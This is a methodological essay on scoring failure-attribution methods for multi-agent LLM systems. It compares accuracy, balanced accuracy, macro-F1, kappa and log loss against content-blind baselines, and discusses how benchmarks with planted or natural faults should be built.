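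Balanced accuracy also does not directly penalize false accusations. A method could lose twelve correct WebSurfer verdicts, gain one correct FileSurfer verdict, and keep the same score. B already tends in this direction. Seven of its ten FileSurfer verdicts are wrong, so a developer who acted on them would mostly debug the wrong agent.

Balanced accuracy still needs to be compared with content-blind rules, because its chance level holds only for guesses that treat all traces alike. The rule that blames WebSurfer if it acted and the Orchestrator otherwise, which got 72 of these failures right, has a balanced accuracy of 37%, well above the 25% chance level. A paper that reports balanced accuracy should also report the best score a content-blind rule gets on it.

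Balanced accuracy averages recall over agents, so it depends on which agents appear in the labels. In Magentic-One, five agents can be at fault, but only four appear in the Who&When labels. The fifth has no recall to average, so the chance level is one in four rather than one in five. If every CaptainAgent name appeared exactly once in the labels, each agent's recall would be 0 or 1, and balanced accuracy would equal accuracy.

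Pooling the two systems would be worse. Suppose the 126 CaptainAgent failures in Who&When are labeled with 100 different agent names. WebSurfer, with perhaps half of the 58 Magentic-One failures, would then count for less than 1% of the average, the same as an expert that appeared in a single run. Averaging over agents makes sense within a system with a fixed team, or over roles assigned from the names alone.

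Few attribution papers report results by agent, and a single accuracy figure hides differences between agents. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 53% for CaptainAgent's data-processing agents, 22% for its web agents and 38% for Magentic-One's Orchestrator. They suggest that a crashed script leaves a clear trace of the mistake, whereas search results are often ambiguous.

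However, they do not define these percentages, which are hard to read as recall. Their default method names the right agent in 67.1% of CaptainAgent failures. If it found only 22% of the web agents' failures, it could reach 67.1% only if web agents caused at most 42% of all failures, even if it got every other failure right (own arithmetic). But web agents seem to cause about half of the failures, and the figure for data-processing agents is only 53%. The percentages may come from a different method or condition, or may measure something else.

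For Magentic-One, the 38% figure for the Orchestrator could be recall. The Orchestrator and planner types cause 18–29% of failures, and the method's overall accuracy is 67.0%. If the method found 38% of the Orchestrator's failures, it must have found 73–79% of the other agents' failures (own arithmetic). A method that favours WebSurfer when uncertain would produce the same pattern, so counts of how often it named each agent would help determine whether this one does.

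### Macro-F1 and its namesake

F1 is the harmonic mean of an agent's recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over agents. B's F1 for FileSurfer is 0.40, despite a recall of 60%, because most of its FileSurfer verdicts are wrong. A names only WebSurfer, so its F1 for every other agent counts as zero and its macro-F1 is 0.19.

The name covers two formulas. One averages the agents' F1 scores, as in the table of metrics. The other first averages precision and recall over agents and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

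$$\frac{2\,\bar P\,\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k P_k, \quad \bar R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k .$$

For B this gives 0.52 instead of 0.50, and for A it gives the same 0.19. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) proved that the second formula never gives the lower score and can exceed the first by up to 0.5. The difference is greatest when a method names some agents too often and others too rarely, so that some have high recall with low precision and others the reverse. A judge that tends to blame one agent is likely to make errors of this kind. The two formulas can also rank methods differently. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask that papers at least state which formula they use.

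Papers often don't give the formula for their metric. Opitz checked 42 overview papers for classification contests in language processing and found that fewer than a quarter gave one. In one contest, a team learned only after training its model that the organisers used a different formula for macro-F1.

Software defaults can matter as much as the formula. If B named ComputerTerminal once, in place of one of its wrong answers, some programs would add ComputerTerminal to the average with an F1 of zero. B's macro-F1 would then fall from 0.50 to 0.40, even though B made no additional mistakes.

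Micro-F1, unlike macro-F1, does not adjust for class imbalance, because it pools all agents before computing precision and recall. When each failure has one label and the method gives one answer, every wrong answer counts as one false positive for the agent it names and one false negative for the agent at fault. Precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal accuracy, so reporting micro-F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

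*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports both micro-F1 and macro-F1 on Aegis-Bench, a benchmark of over 9,000 traces from six agent systems. Micro-F1 can differ from accuracy on this benchmark because a trace may have several faulty agents. The paper's model, also called ASCon, represents the steps and agents of a run as graphs and learns from labeled traces which agents are at fault. The paper compares it with Aegis-SFT, a language model fine-tuned on the same kind of labels, and with general models that receive only a prompt.

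| Method | Agent micro-F1 | Agent macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aegis-SFT | 86.58 | 68.21 |
| ASCon | 86.48 | 71.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.40 | 46.78 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 71.76 | 43.65 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 67.69 | 40.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.28 | 27.72 |

GPT-4o-mini trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 8 points on micro-F1 but by 19 on macro-F1. Its two scores resemble method A's 60% and 0.19, which suggests that it does much worse on rarely blamed agents than on commonly blamed ones. The leader also depends on the metric, with Aegis-SFT ahead by 0.10 points on micro-F1 and ASCon ahead by 3.10 points on macro-F1.

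Jiang and colleagues take ASCon's macro-F1 gains as a sign that it does better on less frequent classes. That is plausible, but luck on a few rare agents could produce the same gains. When they removed the component that feeds information about an agent into its steps, micro-F1 fell by 0.79 points and macro-F1 by 8.73. The macro-F1 drop is about eleven times larger (own arithmetic), which means the change mostly affected agents with few failures, whose scores are the noisiest. F1 scores and failure counts for each agent would help distinguish real improvement from luck.

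The meaning of "macro" needs checking in every paper. On another benchmark, TracerTraj, Jiang and colleagues report a "macro-accuracy" of 81.58% for agents. This figure is the average of ASCon's accuracy on coding, mathematics and general agentic tasks (85.04%, 79.37% and 80.33%), with each kind of task weighted equally. It does not measure accuracy on rare agents, and a method that always named the agent most often at fault in each kind of task could score well on it.

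### Kappa and the Matthews correlation

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement a method achieves. For B, chance agreement is 37% and actual agreement is 58%, so B achieves 21 of the possible 63 points of improvement, a kappa of 0.33. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 0.49. A has a kappa of zero, as does any method that always gives the same answer.

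The chance level in kappa depends on how often the method names each agent ($q_k$), whereas the majority baseline does not, so B can have a clearly positive kappa and a negative lift. A method that names each agent as often as B does would need a kappa of 0.36 to match the accuracy of always blaming WebSurfer.

Like balanced accuracy, kappa corrects only for guesses that don't depend on the trace. The rule that blames WebSurfer whenever it acted, and the Orchestrator otherwise, has a kappa of 0.40, higher than B's. A positive kappa therefore does not prove that a method is diagnosing failures.

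Kappa also changes with the base rates, even if the method's recall and pattern of mistakes for each responsible agent stay the same. In the table, both are held fixed for B, and only how often each agent fails changes.

| Failures by WebSurfer / Orchestrator / Coder / FileSurfer | B's balanced accuracy | B's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 56.5% | 0.42 |
| 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 56.5% | 0.33 |
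| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 56.5% | 0.21 |

Kappas from benchmarks with different label frequencies are therefore not directly comparable. The same effect is familiar from studies of how well people or programs agree on labels. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which error types occurred in failed agent runs and agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, yet kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply an expected chance agreement of 75% (own arithmetic).

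Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) report an even more imbalanced case in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, then compared an automatic label for whether the agent had checked a result with human review, and kappa was 0.29. Of the 81 human labels, 75 were negative, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time (own arithmetic). High raw agreement would therefore mislead here, but the low kappa is also based on only six positive cases. Adeniji and colleagues leave kappa blank when all labels have the same value.

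*Verifying the Verifiers*, a failure attribution paper by Hu, Shukla and Huang, uses kappa as its main measure. The task is to decide whether a coding agent failed because of its own limitations or because of a defect in the task it was given, such as an ambiguous specification or an unreliable test. The paper tests three models with three levels of access to the run, from reading text to executing code. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, reached a kappa of 0.833 against human labels, while two humans reached 0.929. Another version of the paper reports agreement between humans above 0.84 on a sample of 158 across two benchmarks.

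A kappa of 0.833 is far too high for blind guessing to explain, but the accuracy it implies depends on how common each label is. If there are only two labels, equally common, and the judge uses each as often as the humans do, a kappa of 0.833 means an accuracy of 92% and a lift of 42 points over the majority baseline. If one label instead covers 90% of cases, the same kappa means an accuracy of 97% and a lift of 7 points (own arithmetic). In both cases the judge makes at most a third as many mistakes as the majority baseline, which is good evidence of skill.

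Kappa does not show which label a judge wrongly favours. Hu and colleagues examined the errors and found that weaker judges too often blamed the task and built plausible defences of the agent. Recall for each label would have revealed this bias, which matters if someone uses the verdicts to decide which failures to train on.

The Matthews correlation has the same numerator as kappa and nearly always a similar value, so reporting both adds little. For A, the Matthews correlation is zero divided by zero, which most software reports as 0. Opitz slightly prefers kappa because the denominator of the Matthews correlation depends more on how unevenly the method spreads its answers and is harder to interpret. With either metric, an additional error can sometimes raise the score.

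### Skill scores near a perfect baseline

The skill score divides the lift by the baseline's error rate. B's skill score is $-0.02/0.40 = -0.05$. This scaling makes sense when baselines differ, since a lift of 5 points removes half of the errors when the baseline is 90% but a sixteenth when it is 20%.

As the baseline approaches 100%, the room above it shrinks toward zero, and a method that scores below the baseline can get a very large negative skill score. Naagarajan and Streif had this problem on their retail customer-service runs, where the last-step rule scores 96%. Their method had a lift of −85 points there and a skill score of −23.3. Treating the remaining room as at least 10 points changed the score to −8.5. Neither score has an obvious meaning, and the lift in points is easier to understand. A skill score also has the same limitation as lift, as B's −0.05 shows.

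### Giving credit for probabilities

Much of what B knows disappears when it has to give a single name. A method that assigns each agent a probability can be assessed without that loss. If $\hat p_n(k)$ is the probability the method gives to agent $k$ in trace $n$, the log loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \hat p_n(i^*_n),$$

where lower is better. The natural comparison is a forecast that gives every agent its base rate in every trace. In the invented benchmark, that forecast assigns 60% to WebSurfer, 25% to the Orchestrator, 10% to the Coder and 5% to FileSurfer, and has a log loss of

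$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 1.03 .$$

B's answers can be turned into probabilities using its confusion matrix. For example, when B names WebSurfer, the forecast becomes 78% WebSurfer, 15% Orchestrator, 4% Coder and 2% FileSurfer. This lowers the log loss by 0.14, to 0.89. Some of that drop comes from fitting the probabilities to the same 100 traces that they are tested on, but if B's answers had been unrelated to the labels, the same procedure would have lowered the loss by about 0.05 on average. B thus improves on the base-rate forecast even though it is less accurate than the majority guess. An answer can lower the log loss even if WebSurfer remains the most likely agent, for example by raising FileSurfer's probability from 5% to 30%.

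Log loss heavily penalizes confident errors. If B put 99% on the agent it names and split the remaining 1% among the other three, its log loss would be 2.40, much worse than the base-rate forecast's 1.03. If it put 100% on the agent it names, a single wrong answer would make the loss infinite. A poor log loss may therefore reflect bad diagnosis or bad calibration, and the same method might do well after recalibrating its probabilities on separate traces. The Brier score, which averages squared errors in the probabilities, penalizes confident errors less and is never infinite.

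A fair base-rate forecast should also be estimated from separate traces and give zero probability to agents that did not act in the run. It needs to give a small probability to other agents that never failed in the sample, or its loss can also be infinite.

Some attribution methods already produce the probabilities needed for scoring. ASCon computes a separate probability of fault for every agent, but on tasks with a single culprit, Jiang and colleagues report only whether the agent with the highest probability was at fault. The probabilities need not add up to 100%, so one would have to rescale them or score each one as a separate yes-or-no forecast. Jiang and colleagues already use the second approach as part of ASCon's training.

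When a language model answers with a name, one can estimate the probability of each possible name by reading it from the model or by asking many times and counting the answers. Such probabilities are not always informative. Naagarajan and Streif used them for a simpler question, whether a customer-service run had failed. Their Mistral judge answered "failed" for 99.1% of 660 runs. Since 90% of the runs had failed, its accuracy would have looked good (own arithmetic). Its probabilities took 642 different values, but on average it gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (95.5%) than failed runs (93.7%).

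### The objection that base rates are evidence

Chen and colleagues recommend that attribution methods use prior knowledge of an agent system's design and concentrate on its most vulnerable components, much as a mechanic first checks the fuel pump in a car model that usually has a faulty one. On this view, a metric that gives A no credit penalises sound reasoning.

The objection is right about how to decide. If future failures resemble the benchmark's and all wrong verdicts are equally harmful, a method should combine its evidence with the base rates using Bayes' rule, and accuracy is the right measure of the result. A developer in that position should choose A over B, because A is slightly more accurate and costs nothing to run.

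A developer can estimate base rates, such as WebSurfer causing 60% of failures, by counting causes in a sample of labeled failures. The developer runs a language model over every trace to learn something about each particular failure, but agent-level accuracy mixes this contribution with the base rates. Lift separates the two by comparing the method with a baseline that uses the same base rates. Log loss separates them more finely, because a method can start from the base rates and its score improves with every justified departure from them.

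Base rates also differ between systems and change over time. Suppose the developers act on A's verdicts and repair WebSurfer, and of the next 100 failures, 20 are caused by WebSurfer, 50 by the Orchestrator, 20 by the Coder and 10 by FileSurfer. A still names WebSurfer every time, so its accuracy drops from 60% to 20%. If B still identifies each agent's failures as well as before, it scores 56%, which now beats the new majority baseline of 50%. B would also name the Orchestrator most often, in about 39 traces, so the developers could see from its output that the main source of failures had changed.

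It is a strong assumption that recall carries over, since repairing WebSurfer might leave only its subtler mistakes, but it is safer than assuming that the base rates stay the same. Opitz points out that a method's precision on new data can be estimated from its recall for every class, the expected class frequencies and the method's answers. Precision from the old data does not transfer in this way.

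An ideal method would report how strongly the trace points to each agent, separately from its prior, and the developer would combine that evidence with the failure rates of the system in question. B's answer "FileSurfer" is more likely to be wrong than right where WebSurfer fails twelve times as often. In a team that mostly reads documents, where the two fail equally often, the same answer would make FileSurfer nine times as likely as WebSurfer to be at fault.

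### What to report

No single metric shows both whether a method beats content-blind guessing and whether it can tell the agents apart. Opitz recommends reporting accuracy together with balanced accuracy, and recall for each class when there are few classes. Failure attribution reports also need the score of the best content-blind rule. These minimum results fit in a few lines, filled in here for method B, with always blaming WebSurfer as the only rule tested.

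| Figure | Method B |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% |
| Accuracy of the best content-blind rule | 60% |
| Lift, with 95% interval | −2 points (−15 to +11) |
| Traces that only the method or only the rule got right | 22 and 24 |
| Balanced accuracy of the method and the best rule | 56.5% and 25% |
| Failures found, by agent | WebSurfer 36 of 60, Orchestrator 14 of 25, Coder 5 of 10, FileSurfer 3 of 5 |
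| Times named, by agent | WebSurfer 46, Orchestrator 31, Coder 13, FileSurfer 10 |

Readers can recompute kappa, the Matthews correlation and macro-F1 (by either formula) from the last two rows, so a paper can leave those out. For methods that produce probabilities, it should also report the log loss of the method and of the base-rate forecast. Each agent system needs its own set of figures, and for CaptainAgent the rows by agent would have to be replaced with rows by role. Releasing the method's answer for every trace would let readers compare the method with rules that its developers had not thought of.

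## Can a benchmark be built so that guessing does not pay?

A benchmark's designers can make guessing nearly worthless, but giving every agent the same number of failures is not enough. With $K$ agents and equal label shares, always naming the same agent scores $1/K$. A content-blind rule that also uses team membership or turn counts ($x$, as before) is held to $1/K$ only if

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{for every agent } k \text{ and every value of } x .$$

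In a hypothetical benchmark, WebSurfer and the Orchestrator each cause 50 of 100 failures. The Orchestrator causes 45 of the 60 failures with short traces, and WebSurfer causes 35 of the 40 with long ones. Always naming WebSurfer scores 50%, but a program that looks only at trace length, naming the Orchestrator for short traces and WebSurfer for long ones, scores 80%.

### Equal numbers of failures per cause

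Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who tested the voting protocol on Who&When, also built a benchmark called BLAME by planting faults in two simulated teams. RehabTeam plans walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. Its faults can lie in seven places: three agents, a walking robot, the patient, a parent and the communication channels. TradingAgents makes investment decisions with 12 agents, and its faults can also lie in its memory, workflow or data feeds, which makes 15 possible places.

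RehabTeam has scripted faults for five of its seven components. In one, the doctor understates the patient's pain, and in another, a parent presses for more sessions than the protocol allows. The faults occur one at a time, in nine pairs, and all five together, which makes 15 scenarios with 10 runs each. TradingAgents has six scripted faults that always occur one at a time, with 17 runs each. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the components at fault.

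The paper puts the probability of a correct guess below 0.8% in RehabTeam and at 1 in 32,768 in TradingAgents. Those figures assume a guesser who considers every possible combination of components equally likely. Someone who has seen the list of scenarios can do far better by giving a fixed answer (own arithmetic):

| Environment | What the guesser knows | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RehabTeam | The scenarios | 10 of 150 | 6.7% |
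| RehabTeam | The scenarios and the number of faults in each run | 30 of 150 | 20.0% |
| TradingAgents | The scenarios | 17 of 102 | 16.7% |

The voting protocol is given the number of faults in each run, so the fairer comparison for it in RehabTeam is 20.0%. The full protocol scored 42.0% there with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 18.7% with GPT-OSS 20B. The 18.7% could still involve some skill, because the guesser also uses information about which components ever fail, which the protocol lacks. A simpler version, in which agents vote without reading one another's assessments, scored 30.7–63.3%. The single judge is not given the number of faults, so its 12.7–32.0% should be compared with 6.7%.

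Equal counts make it easy to spot a judge that keeps blaming the same agent. In TradingAgents, the GPT-OSS 120B judge identified the culprit in all 17 runs with the Fundamentals Analyst's fault and all 17 with the Risk Manager's, but in none of the runs with the other four faults. These counts imply that the judge blamed the Fundamentals Analyst in every run except the 17 in which the Risk Manager was at fault (own arithmetic), so it could recognise one fault and gave the same answer to everything else. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues instead interpret the result as a default response that happened to match two of the faults, but a single fixed answer could not match both because the two faults have different culprits.

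The drawback of this design is that it repeats the same few faults. In TradingAgents, the simpler voting protocol with GPT-OSS 20B was right in every run for four of the six faults and in none for the other two. If the 102 runs are treated as independent, its 66.7% accuracy has a 95% interval of 57% to 75%. If each fault counts as one case, the result is four out of six, and the interval is 30% to 90% (own arithmetic). Running six different faults per agent a few times each would give more information about the method than running one fault 17 times.

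### Planting faults in successful runs

Collecting equal numbers of natural failures is expensive, so most designers who want balance will have to create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed traces made this way. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains and tests an attribution method on the benchmark, the builders keep only the errors that turn success into failure. The responsible agent and the decisive step are therefore known from the experiment rather than inferred from a log.

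*AgenTracer* (2025), the source of the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, built its TracerTraj dataset using both fault injection and counterfactual replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, relay an objection from Who&When Pro that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before the planted error can drift from the original. Who&When Pro does not report how often this happens.

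Injecting failures makes it possible to balance them across agents but doesn't guarantee it. The abstracts of Who&When Pro and AgenTracer don't give the number of failures per agent, and *ReCast* breaks down the 6,257 text traces it uses by task category and length. Those traces are uneven across error types, since they contain only 14 of the benchmark's 18. Anyone reporting agent-level accuracy on either dataset should first count how many failures are attributed to each agent and score the content-blind rules, which guess without reading the trace.

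Keeping only fatal errors can create a skew. Suppose that builders plant 100 errors in each of four agents, and that 80 of WebSurfer's errors make the run fail, compared with 50 of the Coder's, 40 of the Orchestrator's and 30 of FileSurfer's. WebSurfer would then account for 40% of the 200 failures. Keeping 30 failures per agent would restore balance but discard 80 traces. The builders could instead plant more errors in the agents whose errors the team usually recovers from.

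A better design would reuse each successful run several times, planting a fault in a different agent each time. All copies would share the same task and starting team, so a rule based only on the task and team would score exactly $1/K$. The copies could still differ after the fault, for example in length, so rules based on turn counts would also need checking. Copies of a run must also stay together when the data is split into training and test sets, which ReCast ensures by grouping traces that share a task.

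The distribution of planted failures is weak evidence of where failures occur in practice. In ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the labeled task pairs delivered their attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between services and local files.

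### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Failures made by tampering with successful runs cannot fully stand in for natural ones. The system could complete every task before the tampering, so failures on tasks beyond its abilities are missing. The steps before the fault are also likely to be cleaner than in a natural failure. A method that picks the first odd-looking step may therefore do well on these traces but struggle with a messier one, such as the DVD run.

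TradingAgents is more realistic in this respect because Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left some genuine anomalies in place, which exposed a weakness that a cleaner benchmark would have hidden. One data feed reports financial quarters later than the simulated date, a harmless but conspicuous anomaly. When agents running on DeepSeek read one another's assessments before voting, they converged on the Fundamentals Analyst, which uses that feed, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3% (own arithmetic, from a reported drop of 49.0 points).

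Planted errors can be too obvious or too artificial. In one TradingAgents fault, the News Analyst invents a corporate scandal, and the full protocol found the culprit in 45 of 51 runs across the three models. In another, the Bull Researcher quietly undermines the investment it is supposed to argue for, and the protocol found the culprit in only 3 of 51 (own arithmetic). Each agent has only one script, so it is impossible to tell whether the Bull Researcher or this particular script is hard to diagnose.

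*LongRCA Bench* has 1,140 traces of failures that were not injected, each labeled with the responsible role. In one, an agent working on the forum software NodeBB changed a function that deletes invitation keys but left some of the invitation data behind. A half-finished edit like this is much harder to notice than an invented scandal.

Some evidence suggests that planted faults are useful anyway. AgenTracer's model, trained on TracerTraj, clearly beat the positional rules on Who&When's natural CaptainAgent failures, so some of what it learned evidently transfers. But TracerTraj also includes replayed failures, which may account for this result instead of the planted ones.

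If a language model writes the planted errors, designers could test whether a method detects its style by having it also rewrite a few harmless steps in each trace without changing their meaning. A method that blames these rewritten steps more often than untouched ones is detecting the model's style. A broader check is to score the same methods on planted and natural failures of the same system and see whether the methods rank in the same order on both.

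### Hiding the agents' names

Another approach is to keep the same failures but replace the agents' names with labels such as "Agent 3". A judge that blames WebSurfer because browsing agents have a reputation for failing should then do worse.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' identifiers from Who&When logs in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. They were studying how to assign blame when a text has lost its metadata, for example after someone pasted it into an email, and were not testing for bias.

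| Method | Agent, with names | Agent, without | Step, with names | Step, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All-at-once | 54.33% | 5.22% | 12.50% | 12.17% |
| Step-by-step | 35.20% | 0.00% | 25.51% | 10.28% |
| Binary search | 44.13% | 0.00% | 23.98% | 3.17% |

The scores in the agent columns fall too far to prove that the methods depended on suggestive names. A judge that lost only a misleading hint should fall to about the level of an equal-odds guess, which is 28–36% on the CaptainAgent traces. The traces here appear to be from that subset, since the all-at-once and step-by-step scores with names match those that Zhang and colleagues published for it. A score of zero suggests that the judge could no longer produce the name that the label required.

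The step scores support this reading. Step-by-step still found the decisive step in 10.28% of traces, so looking up who acted at that step in the original log would have raised its agent-level accuracy from zero to at least 10.28%. The step score for all-at-once hardly changed. The drop in agent-level accuracy therefore mostly reflects lost information, though the names may also have biased the judges.

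The larger drops in step-level accuracy are harder to interpret because the scores with names may come from the original paper, in which case the comparison mixes two sets of runs. In Nian and colleagues' own version with names present, binary search found only 1.59% of steps, compared with 23.98% in the table.

That version adds a hidden signal to each agent's choice of words that lets a program with the right keys recover who wrote what. After the identifiers were removed, it brought agent-level accuracy back up from 0–5% to 22–26%, which is still no better than picking an agent at random.

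Removing other information lowers scores too. When Chen and colleagues gave a judge only the agents' outputs from TraceElephant, without inputs or system metadata, agent-level accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. A test for reliance on names therefore has to change only the names. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) applies this principle to a different question, whether the recorded data are sufficient for a diagnosis. Its paired views keep the run and the label fixed and vary only the evidence shown.

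The test for names would replace each agent's name with a neutral code throughout the trace, including where agents address one another, and translate the judge's answer back before scoring it. A second version would swap the names of two agents. If the judge blamed the agent called WebSurfer before the swap and blames the agent given that name afterwards, its answer depends on the name rather than the behaviour. McNemar's test can compare the two versions.

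Such an effect is plausible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that presented the same wrong claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. Relabeling the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 points.

Replacing agent names with neutral codes defeats a rule that always answers "WebSurfer", but not one that picks the most active agent after the Orchestrator. A judge can also recognise a browsing agent from its clicks and still blame it by default. Names can also be legitimate evidence. In another TradingAgents fault, the Safe Analyst, whose job is to urge caution, argues for maximum exposure. The same argument might be normal from the Risky Analyst, so a judge that doesn't know the roles could not fairly be expected to find the error. Reporting scores with original, neutral and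 swapped names would be more informative than replacing the names permanently.

### Better labels leave the skew in place

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) question whether each failure has a single cause. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 traces from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts independently marked every step that they thought contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different strategies in mind. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, for example, while another would accept starting with code.

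This addresses a weakness of Who&When, which counts a defensible answer as wrong if it differs from the single label. But MP-Bench uses the same two agent systems and the same sources of tasks, so WebSurfer probably still gets much of the blame in the Magentic-One traces. A label is more convincing when three experts agree that WebSurfer failed, but a program that always names WebSurfer still gets that case right.

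Accepting several answers can raise the score from guessing. Suppose, as an invented example, that WebSurfer is the experts' first choice in 50% of failures, and at least one expert also blames it in another 20%. Counting any expert's answer as correct raises the score for always naming WebSurfer from 50% to 70%. In and colleagues report that language models find many of the experts' answers when sampled several times, and conclude that earlier poor results came from flawed benchmarks rather than weak models. But repeated tries also help a guesser. In a ten-step trace with three acceptable steps, one random guess is right 30% of the time, while at least one of three different guesses is right 71% of the time (own arithmetic). The content-blind rule should therefore be given as many tries as the model.

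Pakhomov and Nijkamp want stronger evidence for the labels. They argue that a claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs an executed counterfactual. Researchers would save the run partway through, change only the part of the history in question, and let the same agent continue. For failure attribution, this means running the correction that is only hypothetical in Zhang and colleagues' definition. In their review of 41 failure-analysis papers, one language-model coder found one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and a second coder found three.

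A saved state can be hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so it is unclear how often such errors would produce a wrong label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to measure and report how closely a restored run matches the original. They found no such measurement in any earlier method they reviewed, including Who&When Pro.

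Even perfect counterfactual labels would not remove class imbalance. If WebSurfer causes 60% of failures, it will be the correct label for 60% of them. Noisy labels can make the imbalance look smaller. If annotators mislabel 20% of traces, choosing evenly among the three agents that did not cause the failure, WebSurfer's share of the labels would be about 51% (own arithmetic). Correcting those labels would raise the majority baseline by nine points.

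Requiring executed counterfactuals could also change which failures enter a benchmark. Researchers can reset a simulated shop or a code repository, but they can't restore a live website to its state months ago. The benchmark would probably exclude many browsing failures, and would then understate WebSurfer's share of the failures in deployment.

### Balanced or natural?

A test with equal numbers of failures per agent is better for checking whether a method can tell agents apart. But a developer choosing a method needs to know how often it will be right on their own system's failures, which are rarely balanced across agents.

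One test set can serve both purposes if it has enough failures for every agent. Let $\pi_k$ be agent $k$'s share of failures in deployment and $R_k$ the method's recall for that agent. The expected accuracy in deployment is then

$$\sum_k \pi_k R_k ,$$

which amounts to giving each test trace a weight of $\pi_k / p_k$, where $p_k$ is the agent's share of the test set. Setting every $\pi_k$ to $1/K$ gives balanced accuracy.

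The table below shows how much the weights can matter by reweighting the published TradingAgents counts for two hypothetical deployments (own arithmetic). In each deployment, one analyst causes 50% of failures and the other five culprits cause 10% each.

| Method | Balanced | Fundamentals Analyst causes 50% | News Analyst causes 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the most common culprit | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
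| Single judge, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Single judge, DeepSeek | 53.9% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Full voting protocol, DeepSeek | 66.7% | 63.5% | 77.6% |

On the balanced test, the voting protocol beats the single DeepSeek judge by 13 points. In the deployment where the Fundamentals Analyst causes half the failures, the DeepSeek judge leads by 6.5 points, because it catches 16 of that analyst's 17 faults and the protocol catches only 10. The GPT-OSS 120B judge looks acceptable in that deployment but does much worse than a constant guess in the other. A developer who saw only the balanced scores could pick the wrong method, and one who saw only the first deployment's scores would not know how badly the GPT-OSS 120B judge could do elsewhere.

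Reweighting makes accuracy estimates less precise. For the earlier invented benchmark, where the four agents cause 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of failures, 100 balanced traces would estimate natural accuracy about as precisely as 57 natural ones, and 100 natural traces would estimate balanced accuracy about as precisely as 45 balanced ones (own arithmetic, assuming similar recall for every agent). Collecting 25 natural failures by the rarest agent would require labeling about 500 traces, which is why planted faults are attractive even though they are artificial.

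Reweighting also assumes that a method's recall for each agent is the same in deployment as on the test. It corrects for how often each agent fails, but not for how hard those failures are to diagnose. A developer could also label a random sample of natural failures and use it to estimate the shares $\pi_k$. For the most common culprits, the developer could then compare the method's recall on these natural failures with its recall on planted faults. If a method finds 90% of WebSurfer's planted errors but only 60% of its natural ones, the planted errors are too easy.
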